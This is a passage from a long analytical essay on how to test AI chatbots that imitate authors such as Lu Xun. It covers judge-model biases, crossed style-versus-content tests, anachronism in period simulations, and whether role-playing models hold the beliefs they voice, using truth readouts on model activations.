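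The error about Rousseau is in Wang and colleagues' own commentary, and they report no score for the reply. DeepSeek-V3 may well have recognised the old spelling, but the instructions told it to set such knowledge aside.

Tongyi Xingchen's reply still deserved a low content score, because it explained nothing. If it had instead replied, "Rousseau is being punished because later writers admired him," that would have been a good answer, but a grader who shared Wang and colleagues' mistake would have marked it down for talking about the wrong man.

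A fairer procedure would have the judge list every claim in an answer that the passage does not contain, without deducting marks. A specialist could then check those claims and deduct marks only for the false ones. Access to Lu Xun's other essays would help, since a grader who knew "Rousseau and Appetite" would at least have a reason to look up the name.

### How well judge models read

"Head" is also hard to grade from because Lu Xun quotes Liang's case against Rousseau before he mocks it, so the passage contains both sides of the argument. A judge that mistakes Liang's view for Lu Xun's could give a high content score to an answer that agrees with Liang.

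In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify who is speaking. They argue that a judge must do this before it can assess how well a model plays a role. Each item has two turns of dialogue. The judge knows who speaks first and must identify the second speaker from four or five candidates, each with a description. Most of the dialogues come from English novels, and others from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people with different levels of knowledge.

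The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for people. Most models scored between 40 and 60 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models rely too heavily on surface features such as manner of speaking, which would be a weakness in grading imitations of Lu Xun.

The test probably makes models look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues picked similar characters as the wrong options. From more than 110,000 items, they also dropped every one on which Qwen-max, another language model, gave the correct speaker more than 50 per cent confidence. This left 28,565 items, selected for their difficulty for a model rather than for people. The strongest models almost always had the right speaker among their top two choices. These models date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may have closed much of the gap.

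PersonaEval's results are useful for choosing a judge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, while further training on role-play data did not help and sometimes made models worse. DeepSeek-V3 is not such a reasoning model. Its task was easier in one respect, because it was told that the chatbot was supposed to be Lu Xun. But it still had to separate his voice from the voices he quotes, which PersonaEval does not test directly.

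There is also evidence that the form of an answer can affect a judge when the content stays the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The measure of bias was

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers plain prose})$$

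so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that the judge always prefers markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time.

Soumik's results concern layout rather than literary style, and they do not cover DeepSeek-V3. A judge that favors bullet points might give an imitation of Lu Xun no extra credit, or might even mark it down. The more useful result is that the judges varied widely, so a tester has to measure the bias of the particular judge. The tester also has to check for length bias, since three of the judges tended to favor longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

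Better instructions can help somewhat. Soumik asked judges to reason step by step, score five criteria and compare each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but produced no significant gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues' separate scores for content and style may also help, but a tester would still have to check that neither quality affects the other's score.

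### A crossed test

Soumik's pairs show whether form can make one good answer score higher than another. A test of CharacterBot also has to show whether the author's style can make a bad answer pass. Each question therefore needs four answers, with a right and a wrong argument each written in both plain prose and the author's style. For the question about Rousseau, the wrong argument can be Liang's. A real test would be in Chinese, but invented English answers can illustrate the method.

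| | Plain prose | Lu Xun's style |
|---|---|---|
| **Lu Xun's argument** | Liang condemns Rousseau for the conduct of later writers. It is unjust to punish a man for what his admirers do. | The gentleman is long dead and has committed no fresh offence. But others have admired him, so somebody must drag him out for another beating. |
| **Liang's argument** | Rousseau became the model for romantic writers, so an attack on his morals is a fair attack on theirs. | A man who lends his face to a whole school cannot complain when somebody slaps the school across it. I call that good aim. |

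A perfect judge would give both answers in the top row a high content score and both in the bottom row a low one. Its style scores would depend only on the column. To measure how far a real judge falls short, let $C$ be the average content score for each kind of answer, with $R$ and $W$ for the right and wrong argument, and $P$ and $S$ for plain prose and the author's style. The effect of style on the content score is

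$$L = \frac{(C_{RS} - C_{RP}) + (C_{WS} - C_{WP})}{2}$$

and the effect of the argument is

$$A = \frac{(C_{RP} - C_{WP}) + (C_{RS} - C_{WS})}{2}$$

Suppose a judge gives average content scores of 4.0 to right answers in plain prose, 4.4 to right answers in Lu Xun's style, 1.6 to wrong answers in plain prose and 2.8 to wrong answers in his style. Then $A$ is 2.0 and $L$ is 0.8, so the scores depend mostly on the argument, but style still adds almost a full point. Wrong answers gain three times as much from style as right ones, perhaps partly because right answers are already near the top of the scale. A score of 2.8 for a wrong answer would be worrying because Qwen's real answers averaged about the same.

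These numbers also allow a rough correction of the published scores. If the same judge's style score rises by 3 points between the plain and the imitation versions, each point of style adds about 0.27 to the content score. CharacterBot's lead of 0.343 over GPT-4o in style would then account for about 0.09 of its content score, and subtracting that would put it slightly behind GPT-4o on content. Its improvement over Qwen would hardly change, because the two differ so little in style. The crossed test therefore matters most when comparing CharacterBot with a fluent general-purpose model that writes in a different style.

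The same calculation on the style scores would show whether a good argument makes an answer seem better written. Human graders' scores should be checked this way too, given how they ranked GPT-4o and Tongyi Xingchen.

About 50 questions should be enough. If the effect of style varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.22 either way. Writing the 200 answers is harder. The four versions for each question should be about equal in length and detail, and a specialist in Lu Xun should write them, because a language model might add habits that another model rates highly. Readers who do not know the purpose of the test should then say which side each answer takes.

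The instructions describe only the ends of the scale, so it is hard to say how good CharacterBot's style score of 2.885 is. To find out, a tester could mix Lu Xun's own sentences in with the answers being graded. Sentences from the essay itself ought to score close to 5 for both content and style, while sentences from one of his essays on another subject should score about 5 for style and 1 for content. If the judge gives Lu Xun's sentences only 3.5 for style, CharacterBot's score looks much more impressive.

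### Style as part of the persona

The crossed test assumes that one can change an author's style without changing the argument. Sociolinguists have reasons to doubt this. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, describe a persona as a social type that emerges from repeated choices of wording, not as something that exists behind the words. When people speak, they evaluate their subject, show how they feel and how sure they are, and express closeness to or distance from the person they address. Repeated often enough, these stances become a recognisable style, and on this view that style makes up the persona.

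Konnelly and colleagues applied the idea to simulated customers. When asked about a failed payment, their anxious customer says "umm", blames himself and asks for help, while their frustrated one calls the platform stupid and demands a real person. The researchers wrote eight personas in two ways, one using the usual descriptions of character and the other giving levels for features such as hedging, politeness and message length. In text conversations, the second method made the personas easier to tell apart for all five customer-service systems they talked to.

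If the same holds for authors, a plain summary of Lu Xun's opinions is not a full simulation of him, and a separate content score measures only part of what matters. But style cannot replace his arguments. An anxious customer is a social type with no body of arguments to get wrong, whereas Lu Xun made particular claims, and an answer that attributes Liang's opinion of Rousseau to him is wrong however well it is written. Translation into English also keeps his arguments but loses much of his style.

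Irony makes the objection much stronger. Lu Xun's "how lamentable!" about Rousseau's punishment sounds like pity, but he uses it to show that he thinks Liang's reasoning is absurd. A paraphrase that reports only his sadness about Rousseau keeps the literal meaning but loses the argument. If the imitation of Lu Xun that takes Liang's side added "How lamentable!" after "good aim", readers might think the writer was mocking Liang, and the imitation would then make the right argument instead of the wrong one.

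The readers' check on the crossed test is especially important for an ironist. Readers should report what position they think the writer holds, not just what the sentences say. If a change of style changes the position they report, it is part of the argument and should affect the content score. Old-fashioned vocabulary, classical particles and sentence rhythm can usually change without affecting the position, so a judge that gives a higher content score for them is rewarding imitation.

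Having a model rewrite every answer in plain modern Chinese before anyone grades its content would stop the judge from rewarding decorative prose, but it could also turn Lu Xun's mock sympathy into real sympathy. To avoid this, the model would have to state what each ironic sentence implies, and someone would have to check that it had understood the irony.

Style is easier to measure without a judge model. Konnelly and colleagues, who list the PersonaEval results among the weaknesses of such judges, compared the short sequences of letters in their simulated conversations. They calculated how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly distinct. A tester could compare CharacterBot, Lu Xun and Liang in the same way. But Konnelly and colleagues warn that a persona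 can match its specified style and still sound unnatural.

Such measures can also mistake subject matter for style. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained a classifier to recognise sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. It was right 87 per cent of the time on real sentences, and they used it to grade imitations. But when they discussed examples of successful imitation, they counted parties as a sign of Austen and the Mississippi as a sign of Twain. A classifier trained this way on Lu Xun might recognise him by his complaints about critics and translators. Konnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their personas the same tasks. For Lu Xun, a tester could train the classifier on his and Liang's essays about the same subjects, so that a mention of Rousseau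 would not indicate which of them wrote a sentence.

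## Questions the author never answered

When a test of an author's ideas asks only questions that the author's texts answer, a model can pass by remembering the texts. Questions the texts don't answer require more than memory, but nobody can be certain what the author would have said. Wang and colleagues used only questions that the essays answer. Their grounding rule excludes extrapolation, which means attributing to the author a view on something the source texts do not address.

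The rule leaves out questions the author never answered, where a simulated author would be most useful. Somebody who wants to know what Lu Xun wrote about bad translations can read the essay.

### One argument, three questions

Extrapolation is riskier the further the new question lies from the text. Lu Xun's argument that China's stagnant literature reflected the lack of any real revolution can serve as an example.

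| Question | Best-supported answer | Basis for the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Restating the argument:** Why has literature in China not changed? | There has been no real revolution or progress behind it | The essay |
| **Applying it to a similar case:** Another country announces in 1930 that it has had a revolution, but its writers produce the same kind of books as before. What do you make of the announcement? | It deserves suspicion, and may be true only of the government | An inference from the essay |
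| **Giving him a view on something unknown in his time:** Software now writes novels, and most of them resemble older novels. Does this show that society has stopped changing? | His texts do not settle it | The judgement of whoever writes the key |

A model that has memorised the essay can answer the question about China without understanding the argument's purpose. The question about the other country is harder, because the model has to use the state of literature as evidence against a political claim, as Lu Xun did. The answer key for this second question is probably right, but Lu Xun might have known something about the other country that changed his mind, and people do not always apply their own principles consistently. He conceded that China's revolution might be real in politics, so an answer that makes the same concession should also count.

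Even a question about a similar case can misrepresent Lu Xun if it reverses his argument. Suppose the other country's literature has changed. The passage says that stagnation reflects a lack of revolution, but it does not say that only a revolution can change literature. An answer key that inferred a revolution from the change would credit him with a claim he did not make there.

The argument may fail for novel-writing software because it assumes that what writers produce reflects the society they live in. Software trained on old novels might produce stale ones in any society. Lu Xun might have made that objection himself, or been more interested in who owned the software, and a fluent model could defend either position in his voice. Someone would also have to explain computers to him, and probably much of the history since 1936, which might change his views. It is unclear whether the question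 is about his views before or after that explanation.

### What an author could have meant

The historian Quentin Skinner gave the best-known argument against this kind of attribution in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). He complained that historians of political thought expect an old text to contain a doctrine on each subject that matters to them, and that when a doctrine is missing, they assemble it from scattered remarks. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer whom later scholars credited with a view on the separation of powers, even though that debate began long after his death.

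Skinner's objection rests on his view of meaning. A writer who makes an argument is performing an action, such as answering an opponent or defending a policy, and we cannot correctly describe that action in a way he could not have recognized. Marsilius, for example, could not have intended to contribute to a debate that did not yet exist. Skinner concluded that there are no perennial problems on which writers of every age take sides. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* quotes his warning that history otherwise becomes "a pack of tricks we play on the dead".

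On this view, "Lu Xun opposed novels written by software" is false, even if the opinion suits him. But "Lu Xun's argument gives us a reason to distrust such novels" may be true, because it describes what a reader today can do with the argument. Scholars ordinarily apply a thinker's principles to new cases. Philosophers ask what Kant's ethics implies about problems he never met, and nobody objects as long as they say that the inference is theirs. Skinner's argument limits only what we can say an author meant, so we can still use the author's ideas. The reach of Skinner's argument is still disputed. Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* collects 13 chapters on Skinner's essay and its uses, followed by a rejoinder from Skinner.

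I find no way for a simulated author to keep this distinction by accident.

A scholar can mark an inference by writing "Lu Xun's argument suggests". A chatbot that speaks as Lu Xun says "I think" instead, so a pupil can't tell whether Lu Xun published the view or the model inferred it.

A case from 2025 shows how easily this happens. The White House and PragerU, a conservative media organisation, produced AI-generated videos of the American founders. In one, quoted by Santiago Cortes, John Adams says that "facts are stubborn things", then adds, "In other words, friend, facts do not care about our feelings." The first part is close to what Adams himself told a court in 1770 while defending British soldiers accused of murder. The second is a slogan that, according to Gizmodo, influencers such as Ben Shapiro popularised in the 2010s. Shapiro is also a PragerU presenter. PragerU's chief executive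 told NPR (2025) that White House experts, PragerU scholars and widely referenced historical sources had contributed to the videos.

The line came from a video, not a chatbot, and a person may well have written it, but it illustrates a kind of misattribution that a content score could miss. The slogan roughly paraphrases the authentic sentence, so a judge model might mark it as faithful. Introducing it with "In other words" also makes it look like a restatement of what Adams meant. But Adams was asking a jury to decide on the evidence, while the slogan belongs to modern arguments about political correctness.

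### What counted as correct

Daniel Dennett, unlike Adams, could supply his own answers. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports an experiment with GPT-3, fine-tuned on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett answered ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God before the researchers collected any answers from the model. The researchers then took four of the model's answers to each question, without selecting them for quality, and asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick out his answer from the five. The experts chose correctly 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected at least 80 per cent.

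Correcting for guessing lowers the experts' score to about 39 per cent. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48 per cent before that correction, almost as high as the experts' uncorrected score. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, scored 24 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance.

The 51 per cent figure makes the model look better than it was, because Dennett's answer had to beat the best of four attempts. The experts also rated every answer from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like" it. Dennett's own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's 2.34. These ratings are more useful than the guesses for testing ideological alignment, because the guesses tested only whether experts could identify the text Dennett had written. An expert could choose wrongly and still have picked something Dennett would endorse, or choose correctly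 for a trivial reason. For example, on two questions about fellow philosophers, some participants noticed that only Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry".

Even an author's own answer can be an imperfect standard, as the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs shows. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a reply from the model that some robots already have beliefs and desires, which seemed to fit his earlier work better. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence, since he does regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the board.

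The experiment used GPT-3, which is now many generations old, and a current model's answers would probably be much harder to tell from Dennett's. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment with a newer model. The closest later study may be *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), in which people compared real debate responses with ChatGPT's impersonations and judged whether the content was the same. Dennett's ten questions also covered themes he had written about for decades, so they tested whether the model could rephrase his views more than whether it could extend them.

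In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały moved further from the texts by inventing a world of sentient geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can more easily join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. Asghari and Biały asked seven models how to make this world just according to John Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, or Robert Nozick, who accepted any inequality that arose without violating anyone's rights. They counted an answer as correct if it fitted their own understanding of the theories, as a lecturer does when marking essays.

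Five of the seven models were judged to have applied Rawls successfully, and four to have applied Nozick successfully. How well a model recalled a theory did not always match how well it applied it. Gemma-2-27B remembered Nozick only partly but applied him correctly, while Llama-3.3-70B recalled him but failed to apply him. Only QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, also questioned its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for CharacterBot, confused the two philosophers and misread which shapes were at a disadvantage. Training on Lu Xun might teach such a model his positions without making it better at applying them to new cases.

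The marks depend heavily on the graders. Llama-3.1-8B received credit for applying Rawls, although Asghari and Biały note that it misidentified which shapes were disadvantaged and proposed giving priority to those already privileged. Specialists also disagree about Rawls, whom some read as a defender of the welfare state and others as an ally of free-market economics. Still, Rawls and Nozick set out general principles, so a question about a new case can test whether a model applies them. Lu Xun's writing was mostly about particular quarrels, so a question writer would first have to extract a general principle that Lu Xun might not have accepted.

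For living people, a survey provides a firmer answer key. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. They had GPT-3.5 impersonate each person from a short description, such as an experimental physicist's field and years of research, and rate the same statements. The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

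Those figures describe groups, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match for individuals can be limited. If one philosopher rates a statement 90, another rates it 10, and the model gives both 50, the group average is exactly right but each individual rating is off by 40 points. Something like this seems to have happened, since the simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones. An author test has only one person to match, so errors cannot cancel out across people. The physicists' prompts also contained nothing they had written or believed about the philosophy of science, so the task was quite unlike simulating Lu Xun from 638 essays.

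### Keeping the present out of the past

When a question goes beyond the text, the model has to draw on other material it has learned, much of which is recent. The writer of the Inference Magazine essay asked several AI systems to explain, in terms Vikings would have understood, why Vikings crossed the sea. The answers contained Romantic ideas about sublime nature, from a much later period. This trial was informal, but researchers have measured the same problem.

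In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had models continue passages from books dated 1905 to 1914. A separate program estimated when each continuation seemed to have been written. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose, even after it had seen 20 examples from the period. A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages, produced continuations with estimated dates close to those of the real books. So did GPT-1914, a small model that Underwood and colleagues trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, although its prose was less coherent.

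Prose that matched the period did not make an answer convincing. In another experiment, specialists tried to identify a real passage shown beside answers from three models. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require models trained only on text from the period.

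Several such models appeared in 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on pre-1913 text and restricted the answers in its later training to vocabulary from historical documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese, is the nearest to Lu Xun's language, but its cutoff falls four decades before his birth, and he wrote mainly in the vernacular.

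A model trained on Chinese text only up to 1936 would also be valuable because it could not have learned how the Communist Party, school textbooks and later scholars interpreted Lu Xun after his death. If it applied his arguments well to a new case, those later interpretations could not explain why.

However, training a model only on period text does not make it a good conversationalist. *Chronologic*, which Underwood and a larger group built, compares such models with current commercial ones on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930, which was trained only on text from before 1930, was best at assigning authentic answers a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. But at writing passages and dialogue to fit a given setting, Talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. GPT-6-Astra matched the style of the requested date more closely than Talkie did. The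 case for using period-only models as chatbots therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025, though the case for using them to research how likely a statement was at the time remains strong.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score for writing in context from 44.0 to 53.8 but lowered its score for filling gaps in passages from 65.6 to 38.9. The model may therefore have become worse at following an argument from 1880, even though its writing sounds more like that period.

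The newest models fail less obviously, by exaggerating whatever differs from the present, with too many "thees" and "thous" and excessively pious women. A simulated Lu Xun could become angrier and more hostile to tradition than the real one. Small choices of wording can also change a claim. An 1888 textbook calls the ventricular stroke "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation "the primary driver", which allows for other causes.

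### Partial substitutes for a key

Researchers can get an author's real answer to a new question by waiting for him to write it, or by withholding later work he has already written. They can train a model on his earlier work and test whether it predicts what the later work argues. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) builds models from individual scientists' earlier papers and evaluates them on the same scientists' recent ones. In one comparison, the model also receives other recent papers by the same scientist on the same topic. In another, it receives the actual motivation and core idea of the paper it must predict, which gives an upper limit for its score.

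These comparisons would be useful for an essayist too. If a model predicts an essay well only after seeing others about the same dispute, it is probably relying more on the current topic than on the author's long-held principles. The method works best with living authors, because their next essay cannot be in any model's training data. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) has models continue a recent novel, *Never Flinch*, as its author would, given the opening chapters. But a novel's next chapter tests plot and style more than opinions, so newspaper columnists would suit an ideological test better.

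A test that asks a model to predict an author's later work still penalises the model when the author changes his mind for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Specialists can instead judge whether an answer follows from what he had written so far. Each specialist should answer the question independently before seeing the model's answer, and the test should keep only questions on which most of them agree. Their agreement would show that an inference is reasonable, but it would not establish the author's view, since a majority vote on the robot question would have rejected Dennett's own answer.

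Specialists also find some of these judgements hard. When three of them decided whether answers were plausible for 1914, Underwood and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of only 0.554, below the 0.72 of CharacterBot's human graders. Comparing two answers is easier than judging one alone, and *Chronologic* relies on such comparisons for its hardest questions. A judge model decides which of two answers fits the historical setting better, and a Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula used to rank chess players, turns the results into strengths:

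$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the strength of answer $i$. An answer whose strength is 1 below that of an authentic passage would beat it about 27 per cent of the time. The final score depends on how far an answer falls below the authentic ones, whose average score is set at 90 out of 100. Some questions have several authentic answers, which show how much reasonable answers can differ.

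One of these questions concerns a named author, Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. The task is to choose his likely view of how central the colonial official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu held that Indians had introduced Western education themselves before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. A wrong option comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay. A test on Lu Xun could likewise take wrong options from passages by Liang Shiqiu.

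The *Chronologic* team also ran something close to the wrong-author control. When they gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong historical settings, its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The setting clearly mattered, but the model kept most of its score without the right one. The team avoided multiple choice because recognising a good answer proved easier than writing one. Reasoning models that had written poor answers could pick the authentic answer over their own 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

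Comparisons with authentic passages cannot help when no such passage could exist, as with novel-writing software. For those questions a test can give credit for declining to answer. *Chronologic* has 62 questions of this type, which require information that nobody had at the time. The scoring has to discourage both bluffing and constant refusal. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if specialists accept it and loses $c$ points if they reject it, while declining earns nothing. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

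$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with $c = 3$, only when it is at least 75 per cent sure. On questions that specialists consider unsettled, the model would earn the point for declining to answer and lose it for giving a confident opinion.

A simulated Lu Xun could give a more useful response than a flat refusal. He could say that he never saw such software, that he once took stale literature as a sign of a stagnant society, and that the inference may not hold for a machine that learned from old books. This reply meets Skinner's objection because it separates what Lu Xun argued from how his argument might extend to software, and it deserves at least as much credit as declining. CharacterBot's judge instructions would have to change for it to receive any credit, because they require an original passage to grade against.

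## Whether the model holds the view or performs it

People can argue convincingly for views they reject. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this skill in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain conservative positions but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. In response, Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation.

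Anyone who passes Caplan's test has shown that he understands the other side's arguments and can use them under questioning. He has not changed his mind, and Caplan did not expect him to. CharacterBot's exam is easier because it has no follow-up questions.

People's disbelief may sometimes show when they argue for a view they don't hold. One reader of Caplan's post, a former socialist, expected to state socialist arguments easily but to have trouble making them persuasive. When the law professor Ilya Somin tried to argue as a liberal, more of his readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But he points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that they already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. A language model is less likely to reveal disbelief by sounding half-hearted, since it can write a passionate defence of either side on request.

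### A pattern of answers or a state behind them

According to one account of belief, to hold a view is just to consistently answer in line with it and reason from it. Daniel Dennett, whose own answers served as the standard in the GPT-3 experiment, gave the best-known version. We take what he called the intentional stance when we treat something as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett thought that if these predictions keep succeeding, and no simpler description works as well, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs. He could therefore credit chess computers with limited beliefs about the board.

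The account suits a test about Lu Xun, because we know his views only from a pattern in what he wrote and did. It seems fair to judge CharacterBot by the same standard, but the pattern has to include everything the model does. An actor can talk like a murderer throughout a play, and we still don't expect him to kill anyone afterwards. If CharacterBot reasons like Lu Xun only when someone addresses it as Lu Xun, its overall pattern of behavior is that of a performer.

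Other philosophers think that a belief also requires an internal state that represents what the believer takes to be true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Requiring an internal state could distinguish a model that gives answers because it represents them as true from one that gives the same answers because it represents them as what Lu Xun would say. But nobody has settled what such a state would look like in a neural network.

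In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. He also argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, the "Lu Xun" in one conversation could have a quasi-belief about literature that the same model lacks in a conversation about tax returns.

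Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that systems qualify for quasi-states too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model feels like more than one of degree. A defender of the pattern account could reply that ELIZA made almost no use of what users told it, so there was very little pattern to interpret.

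Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing chatbots as playing characters, so that people can use words like "believes" without attributing to the model human traits it lacks. "Lu Xun thinks critics share the blame" would then describe a character, as a statement about Hamlet does, and whether the model itself holds that view would be a separate question.

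Both accounts require similar behaviour at first. Someone who holds a view will usually keep to it unless given a good argument against it, and will rely on it when thinking about other things. The accounts lead to different conclusions only when the behaviour looks right and the internal state does not.

### Historical figures and their mistakes

Charles Darwin's contemporaries believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. A model playing Darwin should say the same. If it also relies on the aether when it reasons about light, the persona has changed the model's reasoning as well as what it says.

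In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built an experiment on mistakes of this kind. They used 15 personas: ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five invented types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the persona or their contemporaries would have believed, and 120 false claims on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. A model that had taken on the persona's beliefs should accept only the first set, while one that had merely become worse at recognising falsehoods should accept both.

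They set the personas in several ways, including a detailed prompt and fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona 98 per cent of the time. A judge model rated how well it stayed in character on open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and gave it 87 out of 100. With the prompt alone, the model identified itself as the persona 100 per cent of the time but scored 59 on the open questions.

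For the challenge test, the researchers wrote one of the false claims into the conversation as the model's own reply, then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classified the next reply as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or incoherent, and only an outright defence counted. For the downstream-reasoning test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, a tester could ask whether light would cross a space emptied of everything, including the aether.

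The fine-tuned Llama defended its era's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent of the time. It often stayed in character while backing down. An examiner who stopped after the first answer would have seen a convincing imitation of Darwin and missed how quickly the model stopped defending the aether.

Some of this retreat could be good acting. The Darwin prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a faithful Darwin might well hedge when he hears that experts disagree. But modesty cannot explain most of the result, because the same models defended true claims from the persona's era 65 per cent of the time. They backed down mainly where modern knowledge contradicted the persona. They also defended only 0.5 per cent of the matched claims that the persona would have rejected, so the persona had some effect on which falsehoods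 they defended.

More training examples did not help much. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona on 4,000 examples and again on 7,049. In both cases, Qwen 3 8B defended her era's false beliefs 10 per cent of the time. CharacterBot was trained on about 4,900 exercises, starting from a Qwen model of similar size, so its answers may be equally easy to dislodge. The comparison is rough because CharacterBot was also trained on the essays and went through all its training data three times, while the Lovelace models went through theirs once.

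### Looking for truth inside the model

While a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sturgeon and colleagues collected the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements and trained a simple classifier, a truth readout, to tell the two groups apart. For a new statement with activations $h$, the readout computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers rescaled them:

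$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of known false and true statements, so a false statement scores 0 on average and a true one scores 1. If persona training made the model represent the aether as real, the score for that claim should move towards 1.

After ordinary persona fine-tuning, scores for the era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. On Llama they ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the persona would also have accepted. So the training greatly changed what the models said but hardly changed how they represented the claims.

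The researchers also trained a classifier to separate the false claims a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time, and the direction it used in the activations was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. The two sets of claims came from different instructions, so the classifier may have picked up differences in how they were written. But the result is consistent with the model representing what a person would say separately from what is true, which is close to the difference between knowing an author's ideas and holding them.

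A truth readout may track something other than truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds or how likely it is to appear in a text. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their figures give some reason to worry. If the score for the era's beliefs was 0.43 after rising by 0.05, it must have started at about 0.38, well above the average for ordinary falsehoods. Claims that many intelligent people once believed probably sound more plausible than random errors, so the change in a score is more informative than its level.

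The readout has some independent support. In the fine-tuned personas, the model defended about 7 per cent of claims whose readout score was one standard deviation below the average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. The relationship is modest, but it appeared in 14 of the 15 personas.

### Character training and emergent misalignment

Deeper training produced a much more committed persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed a three-stage method for giving chatbots traits such as sarcasm or kindness:

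1. People write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, describing the character.
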